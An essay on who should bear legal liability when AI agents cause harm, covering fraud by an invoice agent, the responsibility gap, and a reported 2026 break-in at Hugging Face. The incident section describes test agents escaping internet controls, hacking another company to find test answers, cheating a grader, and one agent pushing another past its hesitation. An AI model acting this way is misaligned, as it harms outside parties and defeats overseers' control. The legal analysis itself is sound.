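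|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer telephones | $120,000 | $400,000 | $280,000 |
| Half the customers telephone | $60,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| The bank telephones | $300,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| The developer installs the screen | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

The customers are the cheapest avoiders only if at least 71 percent of them make the calls. People who bought an agent to stop thinking about invoices probably won't. To deal with this problem, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked in 1972 who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and then to act on the answer. That test favors holding the developer liable, because it can see frauds across all its customers and block them with one update.

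Ability to pay matters because a defendant without assets or insurance can't compensate anyone. But if it were the only criterion, the richest company involved would be liable even for accidents it couldn't have prevented. Benefit is also insufficient by itself, because several parties may benefit from the same system. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* recommends making developers responsible for technology they profit from. That seems fair, but a bank that uses the technology also profits from it, and a bakery that uses it saves a clerk's wages.

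The criteria conflict most sharply when a poor user causes serious harm with a rich company's agent. The user controlled the plan, knew about it and could have prevented the harm at no expense, but can't pay the victim. A sensible compromise is to use the criteria for different decisions. Whoever could have prevented the harm at the least expense should normally bear the final cost, and control and knowledge are mainly evidence of who that was. Ability to pay should determine who guarantees the victim's compensation. Benefit is most useful when nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm, because it then supports residual liability for the manufacturer.

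### What a system would need to answer for itself

Philosophers who ask whether someone is responsible for an act usually start with reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are responsible for actions that come from their own "reasons-responsive" mechanism. The mechanism must be receptive, meaning it recognizes reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and understandable pattern. It must also be reactive, meaning it can lead the person to act on such reasons.

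Christian List and Philip Pettit set similar conditions in *Group Agency* (2011), which deals with companies and other organized groups. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them.

Behavior can reveal a lot about these abilities. Järviniemi and colleagues came close to measuring receptivity and reactivity separately when Claude Mythos 5 called an attack harmful if asked about it, then carried out the attack when it resumed the task. Yet Mythos 5 might still pass Fischer and Ravizza's test for reactivity, because it usually held back when explicitly instructed not to attack. They require very little reactivity because, in their view, someone who would act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise has shown the ability to act on any. This low standard makes sense for people, since a higher one would excuse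 weak-willed people who know better, but a system could meet it and still be far too dangerous to leave unsupervised.

Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be one's own is harder to test. They think people meet it by coming to see themselves as the source of their actions and as fair targets for blame. A developer could train a model to say it sees itself this way, so such statements would be weak evidence that it does.

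A defendant also has to last long enough for a penalty to affect it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting unit with stable goals. Courts need only thin identity to make a human pay, but they need thick identity to deter the AI system itself, because punishing one system does not deter another with different goals.

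Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. Every official act would carry the company's digital certificate. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Companies that choose badly would run out of resources and disappear. This is an ingenious way to create a lasting defendant, but it relies on competition to remove bad companies, whose victims might go unpaid in the meantime.

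The law alone determines whether a system can own assets, however well the system behaves. Whether the system responds to sanctions depends on both its behavior and the law. An experimenter could deduct play money for each misdirected payment and see whether the agent became more careful, but that wouldn't show how the agent would respond to a real fine. A real fine requires a court with the power to impose it and assets that the court can take.

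### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that no human can fairly be held responsible for certain harms, an argument Andreas Matthias made in *The responsibility gap* (2004). *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that people hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible when it works as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer when it doesn't. But a machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in which nobody can justly be blamed.

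*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, noting that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But the law has never required complete control for liability. Employers, for example, can be liable for what their employees do.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap can't be closed "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty "deflationists". The deflationists are largely right about compensation, because strict liability doesn't require anyone to have predicted the harm, and negligence requires only that its general kind was foreseeable. Herbosch (2025) also concludes from an economic analysis in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI is less disruptive than people tend to assume.

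Yao objects that general foreseeability establishes a duty of care without showing how to divide fault among several parties. The criticism is fair, but the problem it describes is having too many possible defendants. The bakery can name a developer and a bank, but would struggle to prove which of them should pay.

The gap is more real for blame and punishment. Suppose a dozen engineers each make a reasonable decision, and the agent they built kills someone. The company can compensate the family, but perhaps none of the engineers deserves punishment. Courts already accept this outcome after ordinary accidents. Matthias returned to the problem in 2009 in *From coder to creator*, which proposed criteria for a purely legal form of machine responsibility that would avoid disputes about whether machines have minds.

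People could also fill the gap by accepting responsibility before anything goes wrong. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes Champagne and Tonkens's proposal for automated warfare, in which someone of "sufficiently high standing" accepts responsibility for what a robot does. It adds that some makers of self-driving cars have pledged to take responsibility for accidents their cars cause. A legislature can refuse to let a particular learning machine operate until somebody accepts responsibility for it, even if Matthias was right that society won't give up such machines altogether.

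The person or company that accepts responsibility for an AI agent needs both the power to switch it off and enough money to pay for its mistakes. Otherwise, a company could pay a junior manager to sign for an agent that the manager can't inspect or stop. Victims could then sue someone with a modest salary, while the executives who chose the safeguards would be better protected than before.

### Blaming the nearest human

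The junior manager would be a "moral crumple zone", a term from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that Koopman applies to drivers. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, points out that a moral one protects the technology at the operator's expense.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticized Uber's safety culture and found that the software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

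Vasquez, the safety driver, was careless, but people who watch a machine work properly for hours predictably stop paying attention, and Uber chose to rely on someone doing that. If only the driver is held responsible, the company has reason to treat a bored employee behind the wheel as a cheap substitute for better software.

The payment agent's bank could similarly ask the bakery's owner to approve 400 payments with one click. The owner would formally have controlled every payment, but nobody can check 400 invoices that way, least of all for text that people can't see. A court should count human approval as control only if the person had the time and information to spot the problem and the power to stop the payment.

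### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused harm during a test that had no deployer or customer to share the blame. On 16 July, Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company found no tampering with public models and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it didn't yet know which model was involved. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking skills.

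OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, which included copying some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

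The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". That seems true, but under California's AB 316 it wouldn't be a defense to a claim for damages. Besides, an OpenAI team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. When agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who responded didn't understand how significant the earlier episode was, and the tests resumed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a June alert didn't stop the evaluation either, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A company shouldn't escape liability because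 the employees who saw the danger weren't the ones making the decisions.

California sued OpenAI in November after the Hugging Face hack, seeking court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged violations. The state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But if every lab had identified the problem, it would be harder to argue that nobody could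 have foreseen it.

The agents would have made poor defendants. About 700 took part, according to the complaint, and they owned nothing. They could recognize a reason to stop, but they didn't reliably act on it. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still gave weight to reaching a solution. Another hesitated for a similar reason, but a different agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

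*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests a better use for such records. Courts would examine an AI system's pursuit of goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards, then trace these back to the people who designed, adapted, deployed or used it. For example, Hugging Face could ask a court to examine whether anyone at OpenAI was monitoring the agents' reasoning and could have stopped them sooner.

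According to Farrar, Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues call a dangerous AI system with an accountable owner a "pit bull" and one without such an owner a "wolf". Farrar's article uses the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate wolves, but OpenAI built and ran the research model, chose its safeguards, and deactivated it afterward. The model was therefore a pit bull that escaped its owner's control. A wolf would be a system that kept running somewhere its developer couldn't reach.

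### Four cases

The table applies the five criteria to the invoice agent, the Hugging Face break-in and two invented cases. In one, a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, and the taxi company also built the driving software. In the other, a user tells an agent to trick a neighbor out of her savings.

| | Invoice agent pays a fraudster | Taxi hits a cyclist | User directs a fraud | Agents break into Hugging Face |
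|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Developer over design, bank over limits | Taxi company | User over the plan, developer over safeguards | OpenAI |
| **Knowledge** | Developer, and the bank if warned | Taxi company | User | OpenAI |
| **Cheapest prevention** | Developer | Usually the taxi company | User | OpenAI |
| **Ability to pay** | Developer and bank | Taxi company and its insurer | Developer, rarely the user | OpenAI |
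| **Benefit** | Developer, bank and bakery | Taxi company and passengers | User, and developer through fees | OpenAI |
| **Who should answer** | Developer, with a share for the bank if its limits were careless | Taxi company | User, and developer if a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the fraud | OpenAI |

A better test score wouldn't change any entry in the last row. In OpenAI's case, strong hacking skills made the agents more dangerous, so a rule that reduced liability for capable systems would have protected the company more as the risk grew.

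The answer is least satisfactory when the user commits fraud. If the developer took every reasonable precaution and the user has no money, the defrauded neighbor gets nothing. A legislature could make the developer pay anyway, but the developer would then be insuring the public against its customers' crimes. A compensation fund that all developers pay into might be fairer.

Separating the builder of a system from the company that uses it would complicate the taxi case too. Courts and tribunals have allowed claims against both. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held the airline responsible for its chatbot, while in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that the supplier of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent.

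### Adding a defendant or replacing one

Suppose a future AI system meets every condition for answering for itself. It understands reasons and acts on them, has a lasting identity, responds to fines and owns $2 million. If it causes $10 million of harm, should its developer still pay?

There is a reasonable case for making the system liable in place of the developer. A developer that can no longer change the system can't make it safer, and holding the developer liable for every later wrong would be like holding parents liable for the crimes of their adult children. Permanent liability could also discourage developers from giving up control, even when independence would make the system more useful. And if the developer guarantees all the system's debts, the system's business partners have little reason to check whether the system can pay them itself.

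But replacement would leave the victims $8 million short. It would also reward developers for setting up thinly funded systems. Arbel and colleagues make a strong case for imposing liability on AI systems, but they don't propose to release the people behind them. They argue that liability for humans won't be enough, which is a reason to add a defendant. Under their proposal, human owners of an A-corp could still be responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

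Roman law shows where a limit on liability might work. Enslaved people had no legal personhood, but some managed a fund called a *peculium* and did business with it. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master owed the whole debt if he had ordered the transaction, but only up to the value of the fund if the transaction merely related to it. A merchant could ask about the fund before agreeing to a deal, so a similar limit might suit some contracts with AI systems. It would be a bad rule for accidents, because a cyclist hit by a taxi has no chance to ask about the taxi's assets beforehand.

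Making the system liable in place of the developer would be defensible if the developer could no longer retrain or stop the system and earned nothing from it, and if the system had enough insurance for the harm it could do. Contracts, technical access records and an insurance policy can establish these conditions, but a capability test can't. The developer should still answer for defects it built in before it gave up control.

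### Moving liability by degrees

Developers usually give up control gradually, and their liability could decrease as they do. Suppose a developer hands a payment agent over to a bank in stages. In the first year the bank sets only the payment limits, in the second it also writes the agent's instructions, and in the third it takes over retraining. The developer's share of each loss might fall from 80 percent to 50 and then 20 percent, while the bank's share rises. If the developer later releases an update that causes losses, its share of those losses should go back up.

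Transferring liability in stages avoids the sudden jumps that undermine many thresholds, such as the hundredth death in Illinois's SB 3444. It also lets everyone see how the agent performs at each stage before the next transfer. Britain's self-driving scheme is similarly reversible, because the government can suspend a car's authorisation.

Sliding shares have drawbacks too. A bakery can't be expected to know who controlled the agent's instructions in March, and insurers would find it harder to price a liability that could change with the next update. Reversing the shift doesn't help people who have already been hurt. If each company owed only its own share and the bank went bankrupt, the bakery could recover only 20 percent of its money.

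Most of these problems go away if the shares apply only between the companies. Srinivasan (2026) lists joint and several liability as one option for harms involving several developers' agents, alongside proportional fault and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Under joint and several liability, the bakery could collect the full $40,000 from either the developer or the bank. The two companies, which have far better records and lawyers than the bakery, could then argue about the split. If they got it wrong, one company would overpay the other, but the bakery would already have its money.

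The same approach could work for an AI system with its own assets. Its fund could pay the first $2 million of any loss, and the developer could guarantee the rest. As the system built up savings and a claims record, a legislature could raise the amount the system pays first, then lower it if losses increased. Any legal status that came with the fund should be easy to withdraw, like a company's, so that a mistake about the system wouldn't be permanent.
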